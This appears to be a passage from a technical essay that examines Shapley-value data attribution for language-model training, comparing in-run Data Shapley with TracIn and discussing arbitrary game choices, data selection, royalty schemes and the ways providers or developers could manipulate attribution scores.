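The uniqueness theorem determines how to divide the worth in a given game, but we still have to choose the game. If we can choose any game, then any set of scores, even random numbers, is a set of Shapley values. We can define a subset's worth as the sum of its members' scores. This game is additive, so each example's Shapley value is its score.

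The same construction works for influence functions. Adding the influence scores of a group of examples gives a first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise without them. If we take that estimate as the group's worth, each example's Shapley value is its influence score. Influence functions therefore satisfy the four axioms for the same reason that first-order in-run scores do.

The main difference between the two games is that the in-run game approximates the effect of an update during the actual run, while the influence game approximates the effect of retraining. An analyst should choose between them based on the question they want to answer, because the axioms don't determine which game to use. The axioms also give no particular reason to name the first-order score after Shapley, since every semivalue gives the same result.

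Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation*, warn that many of the choices behind a data game have nothing to do with the learning task. Their longer paper, *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, explains that the task determines only what the algorithm does with the full dataset, but a Shapley value also depends on what the algorithm would do with every subset of that dataset.

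They give the example of a company that fits a linear regression with 100 variables to 1,000 records and wants to divide the resulting profit among the records. With fewer than 100 records, ordinary regression has no unique solution. The analyst could switch to a version that penalizes large coefficients, or decide that such small subsets are worth nothing. Both choices are reasonable, and neither changes the model the company uses. But the Shapley value gives every subset size equal weight, so subsets of fewer than 100 records carry about a tenth of the total weight. These subsets can account for much more than a tenth of a record's value, because a record often adds most when there are few others. OpenDataVal, a software package for data valuation, ignores subsets of fewer than five examples by default.

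A rule like this can change the values a lot. In the two-example batch from the first section, the Shapley values are 0.18 for A and 0.54 for B. If we decide that a single example by itself is worth nothing, A and B get 0.36 each. A's share doubles from 25% to 50%, although the actual update hasn't changed.

The in-run game avoids the problem of training a model on a handful of examples, because every coalition starts from parameters the real run had reached. However, the analyst still has to decide whether smaller coalitions keep the full batch's divisor, clipping factor and Adam scaling. These options agree on the full batch but can give different scores, so the in-run game has the same kind of ambiguity.

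### What readers learn about TracIn

The equality appears only in the main text. The abstract presents the method as a way to make Data Shapley practical for large models and doesn't mention TracIn. Neither does Wang and colleagues' project page, which explains the Shapley value and calls the method a "contribution accountant".

ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, gave the paper one of three honourable mentions in its best-paper awards. The committee started with 36 papers, and its criteria included theoretical insight and practical impact. The award announcement reprints the abstract, so it doesn't mention TracIn either.

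At least one later paper, *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, treats the two methods as unrelated. It calls the Shapley value the "theoretical gold standard" of data attribution. It lists TracIn among methods that follow the training trajectory, discusses in-run Shapley under a separate heading, and never mentions that the two methods' first-order scores are equal.

The same paper also blurs the difference between in-run and retraining-based values. Ding and colleagues write that the in-run method works by "decomposing the Shapley value into per-iteration training updates". This suggests that the steps add up to the retraining-based value, which they generally don't. They treat retraining-based estimates as "ground truth" and use them to support their conclusions about in-run scores. Their background section defines an in-run value without coalitions, as a sum of changes in utility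 from one step to the next, which is TracInIdeal when each step uses one example.

One paper can't show how common this confusion is, but it does show that a specialist reader can miss the connection.

### Does a high Shapley value identify useful data?

Even a correct Shapley value may be a poor basis for choosing data. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, two of whose authors also worked on in-run Data Shapley, investigated why Data Shapley selects data well in some experiments and badly in others. It found that without constraints on the utility function, Data Shapley may do no better than random selection.

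Suppose A and its copy are each worth 5 alone but still worth only 5 together. A third example, B, always adds 2. The Shapley values are 2.5 each for A and its copy, and 2 for B. If we keep the two highest-valued examples, we get A and its copy, worth 5, although A and B together are worth 7.

Kwon and Zou argue for dropping efficiency, which lets us choose different weights, but this doesn't solve the problem in general. Leave-one-out gives both copies a value of zero, so we would choose B first and then one of the copies, which is the best pair. But if we add a fourth example that always contributes 1, we would choose that example and B, which are worth only 3 together.

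*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* also identifies a class of games in which Data Shapley always selects the best subset. In these games, each example has a number, and a subset's worth depends only on the sum of its members' numbers and never falls as that sum rises. Replacing an example with a higher-numbered one can't make a subset worse, so examples with higher numbers have Shapley values at least as high as those with lower numbers.

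The first-order in-run game belongs to this class because it is additive. In that game, the best set of any given size consists of the highest-scoring examples. This guarantee doesn't extend to retraining, where examples can overlap. In the earlier test on CIFAR-10, the highest-scoring fifth of the images was no better than a random fifth.

### From scores to royalties

The name could do the most harm when scores decide payments, because "Shapley" suggests a fair division of money. Based on their paraphrase experiment, Wang and colleagues propose royalties that would apply even to models that filter out near-verbatim copies.

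The case for these royalties doesn't depend on the Shapley value. Wang and colleagues point out that influence functions also ranked the original passage highly. Any reasonable attribution method might therefore have led them to the same conclusion. The scores can support the claim that a text helped the model, but whether the text's owner is entitled to money depends on copyright law and contracts.

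A payment scheme also has to connect the loss with revenue. Efficiency ensures that the exact scores add up to the drop in validation loss, but customers don't pay in proportion to the loss. In the earlier run with two identical records, the first record lowered the loss from 0.5 to 0.125 and the second lowered it to 0.031. Suppose the model can be sold for $100 only if its loss is below 0.1:

| Way of dividing the $100 | First record | Second record |
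|---|---|---|
| In proportion to exact in-run scores for the loss | $80 | $20 |
| In-run Shapley value, with revenue as the worth | $0 | $100 |
| Retraining-based Shapley value, with revenue as the worth | $50 | $50 |

All three rows use Shapley values to divide the full $100. In the second row, the second record gets everything because its update took the loss below 0.1. In the third, the records get equal shares because the model needs both of them to get the loss below 0.1. The developer and the data owners would have to agree on a game before "fair" had a definite meaning.

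### Copies and manipulated data

The Shapley axioms don't protect a payment scheme from manipulation, because they take the list of players as given. The symmetry axiom can even reward copying. Suppose two publishers own the same article, and one copy helps the model as much as any number of copies. If each publisher submits one copy, each receives half of the gain. If the first publisher submits three copies, there are four identical players, and its share rises to three quarters.

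Treating publishers rather than articles as the players would return both shares to one half in the retraining game. It wouldn't help with first-order in-run scores, because a publisher's value in an additive game is the sum of its articles' scores, so each extra copy used in the run would add its own credit. Removing exact duplicates before training would help, but a publisher could submit paraphrases instead.

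Data providers can also change their examples in ways that are hard to notice. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Xinhe Wang and colleagues consider a developer who collects data in rounds and pays a fixed amount for the most influential training examples behind each validation example. The attacker is a data provider who can make only small changes to real data and can't see the developer's datasets, the model's parameters or the attribution scores.

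The first method, the Shadow Attack, requires the attacker to know what kind of data the developer uses and how the model is trained. The attacker trains substitute models on similar data, then adjusts the examples step by step to increase their Grad-Dot scores on those models. The second method, the Outlier Attack, requires only that the attacker can query the developer's model. The attacker alters examples so that the model makes larger errors on them, because many attribution methods give high scores to unusual data.

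In tests on image classification and text generation, the Outlier Attack raised the attacker's payment to between 185% and 643% of its original level. The Shadow Attack raised it to between 200% and 456%, according to the paper's introduction. The abstract says that the Shadow Attack raised payments *by* at least 200%, which would at least triple them.

The Shadow Attack is designed to increase the same dot products that first-order in-run scores add up. In-run scores may be somewhat harder to inflate, since the attacker doesn't know when the run will use an example or what the parameters will be at that step.

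The one-parameter model shows why unusual data can score highly. At $w = 0$, A's target of 1 and B's target of 3 give first-order scores of 0.2 and 0.6. If B's owner changes the target to 5, B's score rises to 1.0 and its share rises from 75% to 83%. With repeated training, the false target would eventually move $w$ past the validation target of 2, and B's later scores would be negative. But if the run uses each example only once, B keeps the inflated score.

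The developer may also have a reason to manipulate the scores. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* shows that someone who calculates the values can, with little effort, search through plausible utility functions for one that favours particular contributors. With in-run scores, the developer could easily do this by choosing the validation data. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (Shen, Yang and Liu, 2026) argues that, contrary to a common assumption, the structure of the validation set can distort Shapley values even when the training data and model are fixed.

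In the three-gradient batch, A, B and C scored 0.4, 0.1 and 0 for the validation gradient (1, 2). If the developer adds five validation examples with gradient (0, −1), the totals become −0.1, −0.4 and 0.5. C now has the highest score, although the training run is the same. To guard against this, an independent party could choose the validation set, or the developer could publicly commit to one before seeing the training data.

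### A more exact description

Calling the scores "TracIn, or first-order in-run Shapley" would make the equality clear, but readers also need to know the game, the approximation and the optimizer. For the first-order scores in the GPT-2 experiments, a full description could read:

> These are TracIn scores, summed over every training step. They are also Shapley values, summed over a separate game at each step in which the players are the texts in the batch. The value of a group of texts is a linear estimate of how much its gradients would lower the loss on our validation set in one plain SGD step. That step starts from the real run's parameters and divides the group's summed gradients by the same number used for the full batch. We trained the model with AdamW and gradient clipping, so the scores only approximate each text's contribution to the real updates. They do not estimate the effect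 of retraining without a text.
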